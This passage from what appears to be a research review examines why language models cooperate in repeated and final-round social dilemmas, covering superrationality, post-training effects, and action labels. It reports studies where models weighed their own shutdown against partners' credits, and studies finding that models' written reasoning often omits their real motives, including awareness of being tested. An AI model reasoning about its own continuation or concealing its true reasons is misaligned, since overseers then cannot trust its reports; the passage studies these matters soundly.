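Researchers can also test backward induction without asking a model to give up points. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains multiple-choice tests for dozens of skills that a rational decision-maker needs, including backward induction. In its framework, backward induction builds on simpler skills, such as choosing the best response to a known move.

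Raman and colleagues sorted the questions into 13 levels of difficulty and tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it did no better than guessing from the ninth level up. Failed reasoning could therefore plausibly explain much of how models of that period played games.

That result is now out of date. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play against the exact equilibrium in 27 games that its researchers had solved. One model chose an equilibrium action almost everywhere and, as far as the researchers could measure, played as well as the equilibrium. It did not randomize between actions as the equilibrium does, but this lowered its payoffs only slightly in these games. *GENSTRAT* covers strategic play in general, so its scores do not measure backward induction separately. Still, choosing a move in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma only requires comparing two pairs of numbers, which is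 far easier than playing these games well.

Affonso found that models from different companies now play alike in competitive games but still differ in how much they cooperate. This suggests that the cooperative models are not just worse at strategy, since they should then also do worse in competitive games, where there is nothing to gain from cooperating.

Researchers could test more directly whether a model understands the game by adapting the chess experiment of Levitt and colleagues. They could have the model play the race to 100, to see whether it can reason backward, and then a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

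### A partner who chooses as the player does

Some players may cooperate in a last round because they reject the argument for defecting. Douglas Hofstadter proposed such a view in 1983 and called it superrationality. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) summarizes his argument that two ideal reasoners who face the same situation and rely on reasoning alone will reach the same answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, they must then either both cooperate or both defect. With the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, so both should cooperate. The argument does not depend on the players caring about each other or expecting a later round.

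The objection is that the player's choice does not cause the partner's. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent who plays against a perfect psychological twin and reasons that "My action will not affect that of my twin." Defecting then earns more whatever the twin does. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action indicates about the rest of the world, so it recommends cooperating with the twin. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so a model that cooperates with its copy on evidential grounds has not necessarily made an error.

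To test the idea, Kundu and colleagues told the models to maximize their own points, then added that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar, varying X from 0 to 100. Each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing.

Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating earns 2*b* points on average. Defecting earns 1, because the partner defects either way, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. Suppose instead that the partner makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − *b*. Defecting then earns *b* + 3(1 − *b*) on average, and the threshold rises to three quarters. Most of the models that treated similarity as a probability made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

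Six of the nine models went from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often with the same reasoning as the causal agent above. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and in none at 100%.

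The models also responded to the payoffs roughly as the calculation predicts. When Kundu and colleagues made cooperation worth 3 or 7 points more to the partner, the threshold fell to one fifth or lower, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10–30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which should change nothing, made no qualitative difference.

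Other results fit this explanation less well. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another version, five models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that this made the score meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. For some models, the word "similar" seems to encourage cooperation even when it gives no information about the partner.

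*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports weaker effects in a repeated public goods game. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 were told they were playing either themselves or another AI agent. In the first study, contributions under the two descriptions never differed by more than 4 points. Being told they were playing themselves led most models to contribute less when the prompt encouraged collective goals and more when it encouraged selfish ones.

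This kind of reasoning probably doesn't explain the last-round cooperation in the main experiments. De Melo and colleagues described the partner as a participant from an online pool, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no reason to think it was facing a copy. Pal and colleagues' models cooperated with different models as readily as with their own copies, though the prompt did not tell them which they were playing. However, Kundu and colleagues mention later work by Meulemans and others in which models infer their similarity to a partner from the history they have at the final decision. Nine rounds of identical moves might support such an inference even if the prompt never mentioned copies.

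Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate care for a partner from calculation. They placed models on a fictional platform where each instance, or running copy of a model, earned credits and paid 10 per round for its computing. An instance would shut down if its balance fell below zero. The models chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to themselves and a partner. In the basic version, the partner would never learn about the choice, so kindness could not earn a reward later, just as in the last round of a repeated game.

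Claude Fable 5.1 valued a credit for nearly any partner as much as one for itself. It would also let itself be shut down to keep the partner running. Making its decisions public changed little, and Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not a means to some other end. GPT-5.6 Sol valued its partner's credits as much as its own only if the partner was a continuation or "fork" of itself, or a model with similar goals. It became more generous when future partners could see its decisions, so part of its cooperation was strategic.

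The prompts for a continuation and a fork differed in one word, and both described the partner as having the same context. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown when its continuation would get 10,000 extra credits in return, but almost never when its fork would get them. The two partners should be equally predictable, so reasoning about correlated choices cannot explain the difference.

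In another version, the researchers told the models that they would run the evaluation many times and score each model by its average credits. This scoring gives a model a good reason to cooperate with copies of itself, but GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Only Claude Fable 5.1 favored its copies over other partners, consistent with that reasoning. Perrault and Wilder caution that changes in framing can dramatically alter all of these choices, so the results may not carry over to a ten-round dilemma.

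### How far to trust the written reasoning

Much of the evidence about why models cooperate comes from what they write. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons, and it rated the models' own payoff as an important consideration in every setting. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while arguments about joint welfare were mostly absent. If these stated reasons are accurate, the models cooperated out of self-interest.

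Researchers have tested whether models report their real reasons by placing a hint in a question and checking whether models that use it say so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews this work and cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. The same doubt about stated reasons applies to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which studies models that fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. The paper examines 8,807 private notes and attributes most failures of the uncooperative models to deliberate withholding rather than misunderstanding. It accepts that the notes may rationalize the choices, but argues that the patterns are too consistent across runs to be meaningless.

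Perrault and Wilder measured how much of a change in behavior the models' written reasons account for. For example, they compared private with public decisions and checked whether the extra cooperation came from answers that mentioned reputation or future favors. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, it mostly did. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider returns only summaries of the reasoning, and in several settings these barely mentioned the motive although behavior had clearly changed. Claude Fable 5.1's summaries were more informative but also did not account for some of the changes.

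The models' choices are therefore better evidence than their explanations. Kundu and colleagues' experiment supports the self-interested reading because cooperation began at lower similarity when changes to the payoffs lowered the calculated threshold. No comparable test supports Claude Sonnet 4.6's references to tit-for-tat, which could describe a rule it follows or justify its choices afterwards.

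When a model doesn't mention a motive, the omission is equally hard to interpret. Perrault and Wilder checked how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test, since a model that suspects this could cooperate because it thinks the tester wants it to. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 answers, even though the prompt in some of those games explicitly said that it was being evaluated.

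## The same models before and after post-training

A model's explanations don't settle where its cooperation comes from, but running the same games on its earlier training stages can help. If post-training creates a disposition to cooperate, a post-trained model should cooperate more than its base model. In the open models researchers have compared this way, the post-trained version has usually cooperated less.

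### Seven families at three stages

Liu and colleagues compared seven families of open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network), at three stages: as base models, after training on demonstrations, and after training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other in seven games.

The donation game is the closest to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of three players starts a round with 2 points and may give up points so that both of the others gain some. Keeping the points always leaves a player better off, but all three do better if everyone gives. The set also includes a public goods game and a common-pool game, in which three players take a little or a lot from a resource that yields less per unit the more they take in total.

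In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays. In the assurance game, players benefit from a joint project only if enough of them join. The trust game has an investor and two trustees, who can return part of what they gain. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount. If the claims differ, both players get the lower amount, with a bonus added for the lower claimant and a penalty subtracted for the higher one.

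Each series lasted 200 rounds, but Liu and colleagues told the model only that there was a 99% chance of another round and that its goal was to earn points over the long run. The model wrote a short reason before each choice and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. Liu and colleagues repeated the games with 84 combinations of payoffs. The prompt did not specify a final round, so these series do not test backward induction, which they examined in a separate experiment.

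With forty rounds visible, the base models cooperated more on average than their post-trained versions in all six two-action games. In the donation game at its most favorable payoffs, where each point donated gives the other two players 2.4 points in total, the base models donated in 54.3% of their choices. The rate was 15.9% after training on demonstrations and 11.7% after preference or reward training.

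The traveler's dilemma showed the opposite pattern, with post-trained models cooperating more than base models. On a scale from 0 for the lowest possible claim to 100 for the highest, base models claimed about 40 and post-trained models between 60 and 67. High claims are the cooperative choice because two players who make the same claim both receive it in full.

The gap between stages depends on how many past rounds the models see. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after preference or reward training. In the Nemotron-Cascade family, the three stages cooperated at similar rates with two visible rounds (61%, 56% and 59%) but differed more with forty (54%, 46% and 39%).

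Liu and colleagues suggest that post-trained models may stop cooperating after a defection and not resume. Two tit-for-tat players have the same problem, since one mistaken defection can start a long run of retaliation. Models that tend to reciprocate could therefore cooperate little after 200 rounds of self-play, though that result is evidence against altruism or duty strong enough to survive a partner's defection.

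Results from single decisions give this reading some support. In a one-round public goods game, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed at a rate about 9 percentage points higher than models trained only on demonstrations. This difference disappeared in the repeated game with forty visible rounds. The pattern was similar in the common-pool game and the volunteer's dilemma, but in the donation game the models trained on preferences or rewards cooperated less in both the one-round and repeated versions.

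### What the base models were doing

None of the seven base models is close to the 54% average. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices for each model family at the most favorable payoffs, with forty rounds visible.

| Family | Donation: base | Donation: demonstrations | Donation: preferences or rewards | Public goods: base | Public goods: demonstrations | Public goods: preferences or rewards |
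|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 16.1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.7 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 99.8 | 40.7 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 95.9 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 98.6 | 35.6 | 3.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | 43.0 | 37.7 | 41.1 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 16.8 | 63.9 | 50.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 91.4 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 98.5 | 50.6 | 45.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 47.1 | 31.6 | 19.0 | 47.9 | 56.8 | 90.6 |

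Three base models donated more than 90% of the time, two about half the time, and two almost never. The first three account for most of the average fall after post-training. In the public goods game, the final version contributed more often than its base model in three of the seven families, and Zephyr contributed nearly twice as often as its base model.

Much of the base models' cooperation does not seem to have been a response to the game. Liu and colleagues lowered the benefit of a donation in steps until each point donated gave the other players only 1.1 points in total. If everyone donates, each player then gains a net 0.1 points per point donated, compared with 1.4 at the most favorable payoffs. The base models' average donation rate was 54.3% at both the most and least favorable payoffs.

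Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, contributed in 48% or 49% of its choices at all four payoff levels of the public goods game. Independent random choices with the same odds would have made this rate vary between runs by about 1.3 points. The actual variation was between 0.9 and 2.1 points.

SmolLM2's base model took the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in all five games where the players have identical roles and two options. But in the traveler's dilemma, its average claim was about 4 on the 100-point scale, and a cooperative player would have claimed more. Consistently choosing the same label, or the same position in the list of options, could produce both results.

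Base models may also copy what is in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, recorded a failed move in the transcript of a board game, with a message that it had failed, and measured whether a model became more or less likely to choose it again. The base version of OLMo 2 1B became more likely to repeat the move, and training on preferences removed most of this effect. The model is tiny and the games were Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, so this is only weak evidence about social dilemmas. But copying could explain why the OLMo 3 base model's contributions varied so much from run to run, by 24 points around an average of 20%. Copies of the model may have kept doing whatever they happened to do early on.

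Some base models did respond to the payoffs. OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, but 30% when it cost seven eighths. OLMo 3's base model and Qwen3 8B, the base model for Nemotron, almost always joined the assurance project, where cooperating earns more if the others cooperate, and almost never donated. These two come closest to playing like a selfish player who understands the rules, and their donation rates stayed below 6% after post-training.

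On average, post-training made choices depend more on the payoffs. As contributing to the public good became more expensive, the contribution rate fell by about 3 points in the base models and about 10 in the post-trained models. In the assurance game, the corresponding drops were 0 points for the base models, 8 after training on demonstrations and 12 after preference or reward training. Part of the apparent loss of cooperation is therefore a shift from giving the same answer regardless of the payoffs to taking them into account.

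A model can nevertheless lean toward cooperation before post-training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined the internal activity of Llama 3 8B layer by layer and found a stronger cooperative lean in the base model than in the instruction-tuned version. If that internal lean affects how the model plays, post-training weakened this model's tendency to cooperate rather than creating it.

### Telling the models that the round is the last

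To test the last round, Liu and colleagues gave every version the same records and asked for one decision in round 41. In one prompt, they said that the interaction would end after this round. In the other, they gave a 99% chance of another round, said that later rounds would show the players' actions, and told the model to maximize long-run points.

The records followed seven scripts. In one, everyone cooperated, and in another, no one did. In two others, either only the model cooperated or only its partners did. In another, players in alternate seats took opposite actions and switched every round. The last two scripts changed after twenty rounds. In one, everyone cooperated at first, and then only the model did. In the other, no one cooperated at first, and then everyone did. The models saw the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of a script, or no records at all.

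The table averages over these records. The three right-hand columns give the cooperation rate when future rounds are likely minus the rate in the last round, in percentage points, so a positive number means less cooperation in the last round. For the traveler's dilemma, the numbers are claims on the 100-point scale.

| Game | Last round, all stages | Likely future, all stages | Difference: base | Difference: demonstrations | Difference: preferences or rewards |
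|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Common-pool | 43.9 | 59.0 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Donation | 61.0 | 64.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Assurance | 72.9 | 75.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 53.2 | 40.7 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |
| Trust | 73.9 | 75.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |

Announcing the end made little difference on average in five of the seven games. This is unsurprising in the volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game, where cooperating can be a selfish player's best move even in the last round. The public goods, common-pool and donation games are better tests because defecting in the last round earns more whatever the others do. Of these three, only the common-pool game showed a large effect, and the effect grew at each stage of training. This is the clearest sign in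 the experiment that post-training taught models to treat a last round differently.

Some models may have responded to the announcement even though the average effects were small. In the donation game, the average effect among models trained on preferences or rewards was 4.4 points, with a standard deviation of 12.2 between families, so some families probably moved in opposite directions.

The traveler's dilemma results are harder to explain, because the models claimed less when a future was likely, even though a likely future gives players a reason to claim more. Only the prompt with a future included the goal of maximizing long-run points, and some models may have taken that goal as a cue to undercut the other player. The two prompts differ in several ways, so none of these differences in behavior measures the effect of the announced end alone.

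Donation rates in this test were also far above those in self-play, which averaged about 26% over all three stages. The scripted records probably contained much more cooperation than the post-trained models had produced among themselves. The models in this test also chose an action without writing a reason, and answering immediately may make a model cooperate more, as it did for GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's public goods game.

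A second experiment, on the public goods game alone, supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to give a reason before each choice, and either showed them records from real games or hid the records. When the records were hidden, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 63% of the time when more rounds were likely and 47% in the last round. Among models trained only on demonstrations, the rate fell from 58% to 52%. When the records were shown, both groups contributed about 42% of the time when more rounds were likely and 35% in the last round.

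So the announcement lowered contributions when the models wrote out a reason, whereas in the earlier test it had slightly raised them among the models trained on preferences or rewards. The payoffs and records also differed, so the written reasons may not fully explain the change. Still, the comparison supports the view that small models cooperate in the last round partly because their reasoning fails. The records still affected last-round choices, which is consistent with reciprocity but also with models merely carrying over habits from earlier rounds.

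### What small open models leave out

These results are hard to apply to Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3, mainly because most of the small post-trained models do not keep cooperating. After post-training, five of the seven small model families donated in fewer than 10% of rounds when playing copies of themselves. An experiment on models that do not sustain cooperation cannot show how other models came to do so. The small models may also misread payoffs, as the open models in de Melo and colleagues' harmony game apparently did.

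The comparison also leaves out the later stages of post-training, at least in the Nemotron-Cascade family. Liu and colleagues followed this family through four further stages of reinforcement learning, on following instructions, mathematics, programming and software repair. With forty rounds visible, average cooperation in the six two-action games fell from 54% in the base model to 39% after training on human preferences. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, raised cooperation to 56%, and it was 54% in the finished model.

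The description of the instruction-following stage doesn't mention fairness or other players, so post-training can evidently change cooperation substantially as a side effect. Comparing models only before and after post-training can miss changes that cancel out. Frontier models receive more and different training than any of these seven families did, so even the direction of the effect could differ for them.

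### Does post-training make models more like people?

The imitation explanation can be tested on much broader data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison.

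The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the 0.2 that counts as small by convention. However, it has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also checked whether post-trained models predict people worse only because their answers are less varied. If so, their most likely answer should still match people's choices as often as before post-training, but it did not.

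In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ran a test closer to the repeated dilemma. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions. Some decisions came from 195 people who played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a coordination game. In these two repeated games, the base model's predictions correlated better with the human choices in 81 pairs and the post-trained model's in 13. The typical advantage was a modest 0.04 to 0.11 in correlation, depending on model size.

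In one-round games the result reversed, with the post-trained model ahead in 57 pairs and the base model in 14. Post-trained models were also ahead in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before there was any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models from what people do towards what people approve of or what theory recommends, which works for predicting simple choices but misses retaliation and other reactions to past events.

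In the prisoner's dilemma, though, theory favors defection while people tend to approve of cooperation. Shapira and colleagues describe post-trained models as leaning towards cooperative and fair answers, yet they found that these models move closer to Nash equilibrium in one-round games, which in a dilemma means defection. Their result therefore does not show whether post-training makes a model more willing to cooperate in round ten. They give no round-by-round results for the repeated dilemma, but the human data could be used to check whether post-trained models expect too much cooperation at the end.

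Both studies are evidence against the simplest version of the imitation explanation, that post-trained models cooperate because they reproduce human play. If that were true, post-training should not make them worse at matching human choices. The results fit better with the idea that models imitate what people write about games, since the training text contains both textbook answers and approved answers.

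Base models predict people well, yet in self-play they choose at a constant rate whatever the payoffs. One likely reason for the difference is that a human transcript shows how that person has been playing, and base models are good at continuing transcripts. In self-play, they have no human record to continue. Shapira and colleagues also excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people reasonably well, which would remove some of the models that answer at random.

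### Training for cooperation or for selfishness

Post-training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on its training targets. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on people's responses in psychology experiments. Unlike the post-training of ordinary assistants, this made the model better at predicting people, even in tasks it had not seen in training.

Tennant and others trained a language model directly for cooperation, using reinforcement learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward that counts both players' points trains something like the altruist described earlier. A deontological reward that penalizes a forbidden act, such as defecting on a cooperator, trains something like a reciprocator. The trained behavior carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that this doesn't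 prove the model learned a general moral outlook, because the test games resembled the training game too closely and the training took too many steps.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on demonstrations from a version of the dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. They calculated the best action for a purely selfish player and for a player with a moral concern, then trained the model on one set of answers or the other. The game and the assumed beliefs about the partner were the same, so the two training sets differed only in the preferences behind the answers. This study and the work of Tennant and others concern particular games, and neither shows what a company's general-purpose training does.

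Whether such training creates a disposition or strengthens an existing one depends partly on the base model. Shapira and colleagues cite a standard result for reward training that penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point. Ideally, this training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

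Suppose cooperating earns a reward 3*β* higher than defecting. Training then multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 20. A base model that cooperates 50% of the time ends up at 95%, while one that starts at 2% reaches only 29%. Real training is messier than the formula, but the final behavior can require both a habit from pretraining and a reward from post-training.

### What differences between companies show

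Affonso drew conclusions about training from finished models alone. He tested 25 models from seven companies and reported that the company was the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. He suggested that the companies' post-training is responsible, particularly Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which an AI model provides training feedback by applying written principles, but he acknowledged that his data cannot identify the cause.

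Affonso gives averages and ranges for each company but no formal test of whether the companies differ. In a rough test using his rates for individual models, the company accounts for about 40% of the variation in cooperation. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, and for at least as much as the real companies do more than one time in ten. Cooperation also varies widely within companies, from 1.5% to 53.7% at OpenAI and from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google.

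The evidence is better for one company's frontier models. The four large Claude models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while the five frontier models from OpenAI and Google ranged from 23% to 56%. All nine played only scripted opponents. If the ranking were random, the Claude models would take the top four places once in 126 times. But models from one company are closely related, so these four provide less evidence than four independent models would.

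Anthropic's cheaper models did not cooperate unusually often. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time, less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models, but Haiku also played other language models, many of which defected. Its opponents had cooperated in 50% of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6's opponents. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did and responded in its usual way, its cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about 37% to 51%, closing a little less than half of the gap with Opus.

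Even a clear difference between companies would not show that post-training caused it, because companies also differ in their pretraining data, model sizes and methods, all of which can change from one generation to the next. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the base models donated anywhere from 1% to nearly 100% of the time before any post-training, so finished models could differ because their base models did.

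The same experiment does support Affonso's narrower point that the details of training matter. In the public goods game, the change in cooperation after training on demonstrations varied widely, with 91% of the variation coming from differences between families and 9% from differences in payoffs. But each family had its own base model and its own demonstrations, so here too the effect of the training is hard to separate from the effect of the base model.

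Only the companies can make the controlled comparison for frontier models, because they do not release the base versions. Anthropic could run the ten-round dilemma on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at each stage of its training, showing each version the same records of nine cooperative rounds and announcing that the next round is the last. It would also need to vary the payoffs and include a game in which cooperating is the selfish choice, to rule out the possibility that the model gives the same answer whatever the payoffs are.

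## What the action names and the network's internal activity show

A model that gives the same answer whatever the payoffs are may be responding to the names of the actions. "Cooperate" sounds better than "defect" in most contexts. If the names sustain cooperation, renaming the actions should end it even though the payoffs stay the same. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this on four open models, then examined the networks' internal activity to find where the effect came from.

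### Fifty rounds with the usual names

The four models were the post-trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion. Two copies of a model played fifty rounds with the standard payoffs. The prompt named the game, called the actions Cooperate and Defect, stated that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium, and told the model to maximize its own total.

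Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure how far the players' action frequencies are from the nearest equilibrium of a single round. If the two players cooperate in shares *a* and *b* of the rounds, their distance from mutual defection is

*d* = √(2*a*² + 2*b*²)

The distance is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. If they cooperate equally often, it is twice their cooperation rate.

When the models answered with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, which is a distance of 2.00. Llama 8B's distance was 0.04, or about 2% cooperation. When asked to reason step by step before answering, the larger models defected much more. Llama 70B's distance fell to 0.00 (roughly 0% cooperation), Qwen 72B's to 0.29 (roughly 15%) and Qwen 32B's to 0.44 (roughly 22%).

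Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told the models only that there would be "many rounds" and gave the number of the current one. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated game with no known last round, so calling the larger models' cooperation "a complete failure to play Nash" is too strong. Each copy earned 150 points by cooperating throughout, compared with 50 for constant mutual defection. The models did not know that round fifty was the last, so the experiment cannot show how they play when the end is announced.

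It is also unclear whether the models that reasoned worked out a better strategy or just repeated the equilibrium stated in the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested removing that statement only in games with one-word answers.

### Circle and Square

They then changed the prompt one step at a time, keeping the earlier changes. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate in per cent, with one-word answers.

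| Latest change to the prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Game presented as a neutral task | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every payoff *x* replaced by 2*x* + 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models cooperated almost all the time until the last step, when the actions were renamed. The payoffs in the last two rows are identical, so the new names must have caused the drop. This is evidence against a stable disposition to cooperate, unless the models lost track of which action helped the partner. It fits better with imitation of text in which people recommend cooperating. The names were not the only influence, though, because the larger models also stopped cooperating when their partner was the defecting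 Llama 8B.

Under the new names, the larger models' cooperation rates were closer to 50% and varied widely between runs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had the models always choose the most likely word instead of sampling, the rates were 74% for Llama 70B, 8% for Qwen 32B and 100% for Qwen 72B. These scattered results look more like uncertainty about the choice than a switch to selfish play.

Llama 8B moved in the opposite direction. It almost always defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared in a "Two-Player Decision Task". It probably recognized the game and gave the textbook answer. Imitating text can therefore produce defection as well as cooperation.

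Changing the payoffs from *x* to 2*x* + 1 had little effect on the larger models. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which covers 12,000 pairings in five languages, reports that payoff scale systematically changes cooperation, by amounts that depend on the model and the language.

### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs, again naming the actions Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, in which each player has a dominant action but both would earn more if neither took it. The three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time in these six. Llama 8B cooperated 95% of the time in one, 31% in another and at most 2% in the remaining four.

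These games differ from the standard dilemma in their payoffs as well as their names. In all six, the two players have different payoffs. In four of them, at least one player earns only one point more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, compared with two points in the standard game. In one, the pair earns more in total when one player exploits the other (8 points) than when both cooperate (7 points). Some of the defection may have been a response to these weaker incentives to cooperate, so the Circle and Square step in the table above is a cleaner test of the names' effect.

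Across the full set of 48 games, played without familiar words, Qwen 72B's play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen 32B's in 17%, Llama 8B's in 8% and Llama 70B's in none. In one game, which resembled de Melo and colleagues' harmony game, Llama 70B's play was 0.37 away from an equilibrium, which means that between 13% and 19% of its choices were wrong.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models fail to play the equilibrium because of their response to the words "rather than missing competence". The words did sustain Llama 70B's cooperation in the named dilemma, but the paper's random games suggest that it also lacks some competence, because it used payoffs poorly when no cooperative words were present.

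Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar weakness in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In repeated games with random payoffs and actions called A and B, the models tended to favor particular letters. Sobotka and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate hidden facts about a game, such as how often the opponent chose each action, from a model's internal activity. These estimates were mostly more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. In about 95% of games, the best action given the probes' estimates would have earned more points than the models' own choices. A network can thus contain the information needed for a good choice without using it, which is one way reasoning could fail even in a simple game.

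### Cooperation under neutral letters

All five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated when the actions were named L and R, which suggests that cooperative words are not necessary. However, L was always the cooperative action and always came first, so a preference for that letter or position could also explain the result. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models and found that swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Across several games, though, presenting the same information differently changed behavior in only 8 of 71 comparisons.

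*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* has the same weakness, because Blue was always the cooperative action and always came first. The high cooperation rates of its Qwen and Gemma models could therefore come from a preference for the first option. The prompt also told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

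Pal and colleagues ran a control that helps to rule this out for most of their models. They gave the models a single round with the same letters, order and payoffs, and told them there would be no further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never chose L in 50 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 8 times. When the prompt mentioned several rounds instead, the first three models always opened with L, and Gemini did so 41 times. A simple preference for L cannot explain this difference.

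The control also shows that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o can choose the dominant action when a game has only one round, as Gemini 2.5 Pro usually does. Yet all three cooperated in the announced tenth round, which is consistent with reciprocating the other player's cooperation but also with just continuing the row of Ls.

Another experiment by Pal and colleagues suggests that some models have learned to cooperate whenever a game is repeated. Mutual defection paid each player 10 points, the same as mutual cooperation, and defecting always earned a player 10 points more than cooperating. Even a player who valued the partner's points as much as its own would have no reason to prefer L. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B nevertheless opened with L in all 50 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14 trials and GPT-5 in 8. For the first three models, being told the game had several rounds seems to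 have mattered more than whether cooperating brought any benefit.

Llama 3.3 70B also chose L in all 50 single-round trials, so a preference for that letter or for the first option may explain much of its cooperation. That would fit its much lower cooperation rate in Affonso's experiments, where each game used one of six letter pairs, such as J and F, and the letter that meant cooperation varied randomly from round to round.

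The frontier Claude models still cooperated in every round of the dilemma with an opponent that always cooperated. A preference for a particular letter or position cannot explain this, and neither can copying the previous letter, unless Affonso's program rewrote the history to match each round's labels. There is therefore good evidence that the older open models depend on the words Cooperate and Defect, but not that the frontier Claude models do.

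### Following the choice through the layers

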